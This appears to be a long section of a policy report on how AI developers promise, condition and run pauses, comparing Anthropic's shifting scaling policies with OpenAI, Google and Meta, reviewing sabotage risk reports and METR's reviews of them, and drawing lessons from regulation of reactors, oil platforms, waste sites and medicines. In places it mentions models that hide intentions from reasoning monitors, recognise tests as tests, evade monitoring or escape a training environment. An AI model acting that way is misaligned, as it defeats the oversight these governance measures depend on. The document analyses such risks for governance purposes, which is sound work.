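| Withdraw a released model | Further misuse by customers | Harm from answers that users already have | Broken products and lost customers |
| Delete the weights | Theft and all further use | Copies that someone has already stolen | The price of the training run, and evidence that researchers could have studied |

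Deleting a model is the only one of these steps that a company can't reverse. Even then, the company keeps its code and data, so it could train a similar model once it had better security.

A promise to pause is only useful if staff can tell on a given day whether it applies. It needs a trigger, a scope (which activities stop), a decision-maker and a condition for resuming. Without that last condition, a pause lasts only until someone senior decides to end it. For example, a company's rule might be that if a model disables monitoring in any internal test, the head of security suspends all agent use that day, and use resumes when an outside reviewer accepts the repair. Anyone with access to the records could check whether the company followed this rule. "We will pause if the risk becomes unacceptable" has a vague trigger and lacks the other three parts.

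### Anthropic's original promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the company couldn't avoid the rule by training more efficiently.

Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning slightly before a model became dangerous. What happened next depended on how ready the company was:

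- If the security measures for the next safety level were in place, staff would activate them and continue training.
- If they were not, staff would pause training and study the model. If the test had been too cautious, they could write a better one, update the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
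- If the model had already passed the level, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would then decide whether to delete them.

This rule has a clear trigger, scope and condition for resuming. It was less clear about who would call the pause.

Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause, and to keep existing models available to its partners during a pause. This part of the policy is underrated, because a company that needs revenue from its next model to pay its current bills will find it very hard to pause, whatever it has promised.

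The only exception was for an "extreme emergency". If, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify as an emergency. The company would ignore rivals' models when measuring how much risk its own model added, since it did not consider a catastrophic risk from its own models acceptable "just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk".

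### How the promise became conditional

That changed with the second version of the policy, in October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the change to a footnote. Under this footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

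The revised exception no longer required the rival to be a rogue state or catastrophe to be imminent. An ordinary competitor with poor filters might be enough. In its summary of the revision, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so readers would have had little reason to suspect that the exception had grown.

The strictest promises in version 2.2 were to withdraw a released model or delete its weights as a last resort. These promises were conditional too, because they depended on the safeguards the model required, and the footnote allowed Anthropic to lower those requirements.

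In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the language that implied it would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. It now makes some modest promises regardless of what rivals do, such as keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, and lists stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. They find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not meet its unconditional promises.

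### What Anthropic promises now

Under Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, the company's promises to delay depend on what competitors do. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
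| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
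| Anything else | "Strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer | No |

The last row includes the most worrying situation, in which several companies have very capable models and at least one company is careless. The promise in the second row would then no longer apply, because it requires strong evidence about *all* competitors.

The promise in the first row can also lapse before the safety argument is finished. If Anthropic is three months ahead and stops completely while its rivals continue at the same pace, its lead will be gone in about three months, and it may then resume.

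Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met in November, based on models it expects to build. Whether it now has to delay therefore depends largely on its competitors. It would be hard to find clear evidence that none of them is close, since OpenAI reportedly has unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

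In April 2026, Anthropic added the sentence about strongly considering a pause, and described the update as mostly clarification. Amodei went a little further in November, writing in an aside in his essay that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it does require the people running the company to change their minds, and nobody outside could tell when they had.

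### Clauses at other companies

Other developers had similar exceptions before Anthropic rewrote its policy. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

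This is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, under which a rival only had to be on track to cross a threshold. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is especially useful because it prevents two companies from citing each other's weaknesses until neither has any safeguards left. But OpenAI's safeguards can still end up only slightly better than those of the least careful developer.

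Google was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It set no test for deciding this and did not promise to tell anyone what it decided.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) builds the comparison with rivals' models into its thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model arguably doesn't enable it uniquely, so the threshold might never be crossed. The safeguards tied to that threshold would then not apply, and Meta would not need to announce an exception to them.

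### The debate over version 3.0

Anthropic defends its change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. The company had not yet faced this situation, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

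Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. Second, the federal government had shown little interest in regulating AI safety. Third, one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for stronger models. The announcement quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

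Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, has given the fullest defence of it. He thought that within about two years Anthropic might cross thresholds that would require it to protect its model weights from states. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or imposing restrictions so heavy that they would amount to a pause. Since Anthropic could not prove that its models were dangerous, he expected outsiders to see such a pause as a false alarm.

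Karnofsky also thought the old rule distorted the company's judgement. If declaring a threshold crossed means stopping work for years, staff have a strong reason to find that the model is just below it. Williams and Freund take this problem seriously, and supporters of strict rules should too, because a pause rule does little good if it makes the company less honest about when to pause.

He credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build much better defences against jailbreaks, but he thinks a public goal can create that pressure without an ironclad promise. He didn't want the company to commit in advance to pausing alone, though he doesn't rule out that doing so could someday be the best way to raise the alarm.

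Critics replied that Anthropic had removed its most important promise. They argued that in 2023 competition was already the obvious reason a company might not want to pause, so a promise that gives way to competition fails in the situation it was made for. In their view, a policy that the company can rewrite whenever pausing looks unattractive was never a commitment.

Some also felt misled. They reported that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and that people had made career decisions on that understanding. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression, though he noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He was surprised to have seen so few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. The footnote supports his claim that the promise was never absolute, but a footnote is a poor place for a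 condition that everything else depends on. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

Critics also objected that Anthropic treated the political climate as fixed when the company could help change it. If competition was forcing Anthropic to drop a safeguard it believed in, they wanted it to say so loudly and campaign for a pause that covered everyone. Williams and Freund make the milder argument that Anthropic's own reasoning commits it to pushing harder for regulation.

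#### The assessment by Williams and Freund

Williams and Freund published their assessment with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but speak only for themselves. Their first reaction was rather negative. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a real pause would have sent a credible warning, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying deployment would not have the same effect. They worried that other companies would weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse.

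They became more positive after studying the details. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it but used the footnote to get around it, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. They prefer the last option. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw less of a loss than other critics did. They still wanted more promises that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for safety work or board approval before the company deploys very capable models.

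#### How far the lone-pause argument goes

The argument against one company pausing on its own is strongest for training. A company that stops training can fall behind the frontier, where it may lose influence and its safety research may become less useful. Withholding a release costs money but need not slow research, because the company can keep training and studying the model. Anthropic could therefore have kept an unconditional promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards, even if it no longer felt able to make one about training.

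How much one company's pause achieves depends on the type of danger. It may do little against misuse, because an attacker can turn to another company's model. It can do more against loss of control, because each company's models add their own risk. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of a model with catastrophic results, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If one company stops, the chance falls by about a fifth, to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%.

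Anthropic might answer that its models are safer than average, and that it prevents more harm by setting an example at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) questions the second point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts that a company behind its rivals can still raise standards, though less powerfully. If so, losing its lead through a pause would weaken Anthropic's influence but not end it.

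### Anthropic's pause on general release

In November 2026, Anthropic showed that it would hold back models even when no promise required it to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard Anthropic thought more capable models required. The pause had already delayed some launches.

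Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model, limiting what staff could do with it while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Both decisions were separate from the six-week delay to pretraining, though Johnson describes them as one.

This is a fairly good pause rule. The trigger is a known weakness, the scope is clear, and release resumes when the company has fixed the problem, however long that takes. But Anthropic decides when the classifiers are good enough. Outsiders could check that decision much better if the company published the test results it requires before resuming release.

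The current policy did not require Anthropic to pause, or to wait for its rivals before pausing. The pause therefore supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without binding itself. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if pausing threatened its position, because this pause leaves most research untouched.

Anthropic could also afford the pause. It had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcements (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading doesn't prove much, especially since rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But investors didn't panic, which gives companies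 that fear their reaction to a short pause one encouraging example.

### Pausing together

If the main objection to a pause is that rivals won't join it, the obvious remedy is an agreement under which they do. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, set out how this could work:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
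3. The other developers are told about the result and pause related work.
4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, when one developer reports a dangerous result, its rivals have to stop too, whereas an ordinary company policy stops only the developer that reports it. Honest reporting therefore puts a developer at much less of a competitive disadvantage. A developer could still hide a bad result to keep everyone working, so it matters who runs the tests.

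Alaga and Schuett describe four ways for AI developers to coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests, or obey a law that requires them to pause. The last three are harder to arrange than a voluntary pause, but also harder to abandon. The biggest legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products.

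The version with a shared auditor now looks more practical than it did in 2023, because METR has evaluators working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies agreed, METR could tell each of them whether the other had crossed a threshold or finished a safeguard, without revealing how either model worked. Its reports could also give Anthropic the evidence about rivals that it needs before its conditional promises apply.

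#### Agreed limits on capability

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

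Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If their account is right, it supports Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, but also shows that a company can accept that disadvantage and still compete.

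Altman and Brockman's proposal lacks most parts of a usable pause rule. As Constantin notes, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

One proposal for common limits on training would measure progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had suggested earlier that month. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's more specific version. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.7, and the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse at the same time. The milestone for passing the first limit might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

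Davidmanheim objects that companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and log-perplexity is the average prediction error per token. Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its average. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,300. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, the first scores 1.0, while the second scores 0.72 and appears to be almost at the limit.

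Companies could fix this by measuring the total error on the same secret set of texts and dividing it by the number of characters, which is the same for everyone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised problems that are harder to fix.

#### Kaplan's criticism

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's proposal, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, such as leaving out gains from reinforcement learning.

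凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives figures that show the size of that omission. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

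Like Larsen and colleagues, Kaplan thinks companies could game the limit, and he adds that they would lose almost nothing by doing so. If only pretraining counted towards the limit, they would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

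Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but these criticisms don't depend on whose models the limit would stop. 凤凰网 reports that, alongside loss, he would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Developers could set a limit on each of these and pause when a model reached any one of them. A developer that disguised its loss would still have to stop if its model became too good at evading monitors. But developers would have to agree on four limits, and they haven't yet agreed on one. The ability to evade monitoring is also especially hard to measure, since a model that has it may be able to hide it.

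## Finishing the argument and ending interim permission

The interim period can end in four ways: it reaches an expiry date, someone with authority accepts the safety argument, someone with authority rejects it, or the company changes the rule that required the argument.

If the safety argument is accepted, the developer can use the model within the argument's scope. The accepted argument may be that the model lacks the dangerous ability after all, a possibility Anthropic left open when it provisionally activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. If the argument is rejected, the developer has to improve the safeguards or narrow the model's use. Letting the interim permission expire has the same effect as a rejection but doesn't require anyone to make a decision, so an expiry date is most useful when the decision is repeatedly delayed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no expiry date for interim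 measures. Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved them, they could continue until the required safeguards were finished.

### Who accepts the argument

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and Google also decides internally. Outsiders usually learn the result from a system card on launch day. Anthropic has published the most detail about its procedure, which it changed a great deal in February 2026.

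| | Version 2.2 (May 2025 to February 2026) | Version 3.4 (since July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A report on each required safeguard | A risk report every three to six months |
| What it has to establish | The safeguards meet the required standard | How much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role |
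| When the board and trust otherwise hear | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after approval |
| Outside comment | Sought in general, and probably before high-stakes decisions | Compulsory in some cases, with 30 days to comment |
| Renewal | At least once a year | With each new report |

The second row matters most. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards met the standard. Under the new one, it can report a significant risk and still go ahead if it thinks the benefits are large enough. Its promise to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms makes its reports more honest, but acceptance no longer means that the risk is below a fixed level.

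Renewal has improved because Anthropic must now reconsider its whole assessment at least twice a year, and each report must also cover how the company's safeguards have changed since the previous one.

The board and trust get a vote when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to that risk. It must then also describe its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A stronger check makes sense here because every developer can make the same argument about the others. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so one of the two people who can otherwise approve a report alone would probably decide whether the argument's role is "major".

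#### When outsiders comment

Anthropic must get an outside review of any report that covers a model above its automated-research threshold if the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review. The trust had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), though METR reviewed part of that report anyway.

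The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see nearly everything and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. At least 200 employees see the full report. The public sees a redacted version and the reviewers' commentary, but not drafts that executives sent back.

The main weakness of the outside review is its timing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before sharing it with the board and trust. Outside reviewers receive it up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments can arrive 37 days after the board gets the report. By then, the company may already have acted on it. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board's review, but hasn't committed to doing so. It also doesn't promise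 to reverse a decision if the reviewers disagree.

The reviewers' commentary can also be out of date. If Anthropic publishes a report on the day it goes to the board, and the report describes its models as of 30 days earlier, the commentary may concern the models as they were 67 days before. Effective compute nearly doubles in that time at the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated for 2018–2024.

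### The sabotage risk reports

Anthropic's reports on sabotage are the best available test of how this works in practice. Policy 2.2 required an affirmative case on misalignment for any model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic never declared that a model had crossed that threshold, but it wrote two such reports, one as practice and one as a precaution.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a practice report on Claude Opus 4, to discover any problems before a report became compulsory. They put completeness ahead of speed, and concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not completely negligible. They called it a "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it was below a preset level.

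When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every more capable frontier model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. The first report under this promise covered Claude Opus 4.6. Later in February 2026, the company published its first periodic risk report, which covered automated research as well as sabotage.

| Model and subject | Release | Anthropic's report | METR's published review | Release to report | Release to review |
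|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, sabotage | May 22, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 159 days | 159 days |
| Opus 4.1, sabotage (same report) | August 5, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 84 days | 84 days |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage | February 5, 2026 | February 10, 2026 | March 12, 2026 | 5 days | 35 days |
| Opus 4.6, automated research | February 5, 2026 | February 2026 | May 8, 2026 | At most 23 days | 92 days |

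Anthropic became much faster at writing the reports. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, though, even a five-day delay would have been too long, because policy 2.2 required the safeguards, including the affirmative case, before release. The company's leaders may have had the report in time, since Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had already prepared the report and would publish it shortly after launch. But customers were using the model before anyone outside Anthropic could read the case for its safety.

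The outside reviews were slower, and all came after release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took from August 20, when the evaluators received a draft, to October 28, but METR finished it before Anthropic published the practice report. For Opus 4.6, METR began on February 11, the day after publication.

#### What the reviews changed

An earlier draft of METR's review of the Opus 4 report listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final review listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. The most valuable correction concerned the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to hide those signs. Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of such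 training. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

Anthropic's leaders could easily have accepted the argument with that mistake in it. The staff who wrote the report found the evidence themselves once someone asked, so they weren't hiding anything. An outside reviewer who can ask follow-up questions before leaders accept the argument is therefore much more useful than one who comments on the finished text.

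Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 examined eight ways the model could help bring about a later catastrophe. It argued that the model probably had no coherent dangerous goals, could not have hidden such goals from Anthropic's tests, and would struggle to carry out ambitious plans under monitoring.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. METR was uncertain, though, whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding its goals, because the model might have recognised some of the tests as tests. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees, which METR didn't trust to catch dangerous new skills. METR also recommended extending the monitoring of Anthropic's coding agents from 10% of use to nearly all of it.

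These are serious gaps in an argument about a model that was already in wide use. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been publicly available for weeks without major incidents, so some of the evidence that the release was safe came from the release itself.

That complicates the case for requiring reviews before launch. METR delivered its first draft in 14 days, so a reviewer who received the report on January 22 could have answered by the launch on February 5. But the reviewer would have had no record of the model's public use to rely on and might have endorsed the conclusion less firmly. A developer could get some of the same evidence more safely by releasing the model to a small group first and having the review cover that period. Weeks without incident are also better evidence about common failures than about sabotage that a model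 might delay until it had a good opportunity.

METR's review of Opus 4.6 was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic's only redactions led METR to reword one minor point. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

#### A conclusion without enough evidence

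METR (2026) was more critical of the February report's section on automated research and did not think that the report adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The employee survey was again too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

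METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

Reviewers of a chemical plant's safety case normally send it back if they find the evidence inadequate, even if they suspect that the plant is safe, and the engineer who submitted it could not expect to keep the plant running. Here, METR expected Anthropic to amend the text, and the model stayed on sale.

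METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. When it appeared, Anthropic staff had been using the stronger Claude Mythos Preview for 73 days. Even a perfect review would have come too late to affect decisions about Mythos Preview, which was by then the model that mattered most.

Some of this delay should be avoidable. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons filters had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. The system took 24–48 hours to do work that had taken outside testers weeks or months. Evaluators who already work inside the company could also start reading evidence before anyone drafts a report. Judging an argument about a model's goals will probably remain slow, because running tests faster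 doesn't show whether the model recognised them as tests.

### When an accepted argument fails

An accepted safety argument can later turn out to be wrong. On August 14, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. It downgraded its own February safety verdict, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors may well have done nothing dangerous, but the February assessment had relied on an inaccurate account of the company's safeguards, and the public did not learn this for nearly six months.

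A safety argument can also become outdated without containing a mistake. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability had begun to "saturate" by August, meaning that they no longer registered improvements. A conclusion based on such tests becomes less reliable with every new model.

Acceptance should therefore lapse when one of the argument's main assumptions fails, whatever the date. Anthropic began doing this in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report by listing the claims that had to remain true for its assessment to cover other models. METR suggested adding the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, since another developer might have less thorough safeguards, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage. To turn such a list into an expiry rule, a company would have to check each claim on a schedule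 and say what happens to the model if one is false.

### When the rule changes

Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on February 10, 2026, to meet a duty in its policy. It replaced that policy two weeks later, and METR's review came out 16 days after that. If Opus 4.6 had been in an interim period under the old rule, the period would have ended without anyone accepting or rejecting the argument.

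In this case the change removed the requirement that Anthropic show it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which was the part that could have delayed a release. The change did not reduce reporting, since Anthropic previously had to write sabotage reports only for models above a threshold and now covers the subject regularly for all its public models.

Rules have continued to change quickly, with Anthropic issuing five versions of its policy in the 134 days from February 24 to July 8. The last version specified that the automated-research threshold would not count as crossed if AI dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic made this change because it wanted the threshold to capture progress that feeds on itself. Still, the revision took effect a week before the date on which METR later thought a crossing plausible.

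Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. A company could limit the harm from such changes by applying any looser rule only to models that enter the interim period after the change. It could still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't use the correction to release a model already in the interim period.

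A company can move its own deadlines in the same way. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of its most ambitious security research by May 15, 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to September 30 so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. That may have been the right priority. In October, it judged that it had broadly achieved the goals, though it had done little work on the matching physical security. Readers can at least see such changes in the roadmap, and Anthropic is clear that its dates are goals rather than commitments.

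### How other industries limit interim permission

Regulators of reactors, oil platforms, waste sites and medicines have all let operators continue temporarily without meeting every safety requirement. They have used quite different methods to end that permission, with different results.

#### Failed equipment in nuclear plants

The operating licence of an American nuclear reactor lists the safety equipment that must work and how long the reactor may run if an item fails. Plants have emergency diesel generators to supply power if they lose their connection to the grid. Under a common version of these rules, if one of two generators fails, the operator has 72 hours to repair it. If both fail, one must be working again within two hours. An operator who misses the limit must stop power operation within six hours and bring the reactor to a cold shutdown within 36.

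The limits work because the risk grows with time. If a grid failure is equally likely on any day, the chance of one during 72 hours without a backup generator is about 0.8% of the chance over a year. Engineers can judge whether that risk is tolerable and allow less time for worse faults.

Regulators sometimes extend the limits. A diesel generator at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona broke down during a test in December 2016. The licence gave the operator ten days to repair it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and the reactor kept running. An extension that long weakens the rule, but the operator had to apply for it, give technical reasons and persuade an outside body.

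AI developers can't copy the time limits used for reactors. A reactor with a broken generator has an accepted safety case for normal operation and has lost one known part of it, whereas a model in the interim period has never had an accepted argument for the use in question. Nobody has reliable failure rates for AI safeguards either, so a limit of 14 or 60 days is a judgement, not a calculation. Developers can still use the rule that worse faults get less time. For example, a company might allow a month to repair a filter that misses some biology questions, but an hour to restore monitoring of agents with access to its training code.

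#### Existing oil platforms

Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in July 1988. A public inquiry recommended them in November 1990. Parliament and the regulator could not close every existing platform while operators wrote their safety cases, so the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 gave existing installations two deadlines. The regulations took effect on May 31, 1993. Operators had to submit a safety case for each existing installation by November 30 of that year, and could not operate the installation after November 30, 1995, unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case.

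Operators submitted their cases on time, and by November 1995 the regulator had accepted one for every installation still in use. Having separate deadlines for submission and acceptance helped, because operators could not wait until the last month to start, and the regulator had two years to read the cases and ask for changes.

A two-year deadline is far too long for AI. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than nine months after Opus 4, so a developer could replace a model several times before anyone had to accept an argument for it. Platforms also change more slowly than AI models, and engineers had decades of experience with their main hazards. The British regulator could legally stop a platform from operating, whereas the people who accept an AI developer's argument mostly work for the developer. The interim period existed because the platforms were older than the rule. A developer that has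 just trained a model under an existing policy has a weaker claim to extra time, since it already knew what it would have to show.

#### Hazardous waste sites

American waste law shows what can happen when interim permission has no expiry date. Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1976, and the main rules for hazardous waste took effect in November 1980. Existing sites that notified the government and filed the first part of a permit application received "interim status". This let them keep operating under basic standards until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided whether to grant a full permit.

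The agency had thousands of applications to process, and by 1984 few sites where companies buried waste or stored it in ponds had a full permit. The delay benefited operators whose sites would not have qualified. In November 1984, Congress decided that a land disposal site would lose its interim status on November 8, 1985, unless its operator had submitted the complete permit application and certified that the site met the rules on monitoring groundwater and on having the money to pay for closure and accidents.

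Around a thousand sites, most of those covered, lost their interim status. Congress also required the EPA to decide on the remaining land disposal permits by November 1988.

This is probably the closest parallel to an interim period that drags on. A site could lose its permission because the operator had not done the required work, and the EPA did not have to prove that the site was dangerous. It was also easy to check whether an operator had monitoring wells. Nobody can certify the claim that "the model's misaligned actions pose very low risk" in the same way, so an AI rule would have to use simpler conditions, such as whether the developer has delivered a complete argument and whether named tests have been run on the final model.

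The comparison is less useful for what happens after operations stop. A closed waste site can keep leaking for decades, but a model that nobody runs does little harm unless someone steals it. Ending permission early should therefore be easier to justify for AI.

#### Medicines approved early

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve drugs for serious illnesses based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The manufacturer then has to run a further trial to confirm that patients do better. Patients who can't wait get access years earlier, and many of these drugs have turned out to work.

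The trials are often late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 approvals of this kind, of which 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those, at least one trial was past its original completion date.

Removing a drug that fails its trial can also take years. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth. A larger trial found no such benefit in 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in 2020. The manufacturer contested this, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023. Congress made withdrawal quicker in December 2022 and allowed the agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug.

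AI developers release models on incomplete evidence in much the same way. METR's use of the weeks after the Opus 4.6 launch resembles a confirmatory trial, but a much weaker one, because it had no comparison group and no result that would have counted as failure. A patient may benefit from an unproven drug and can refuse it, while the victims of a biological weapon or an escaped AI agent would not have agreed to the risk. A developer may also update its model every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same during its trial.

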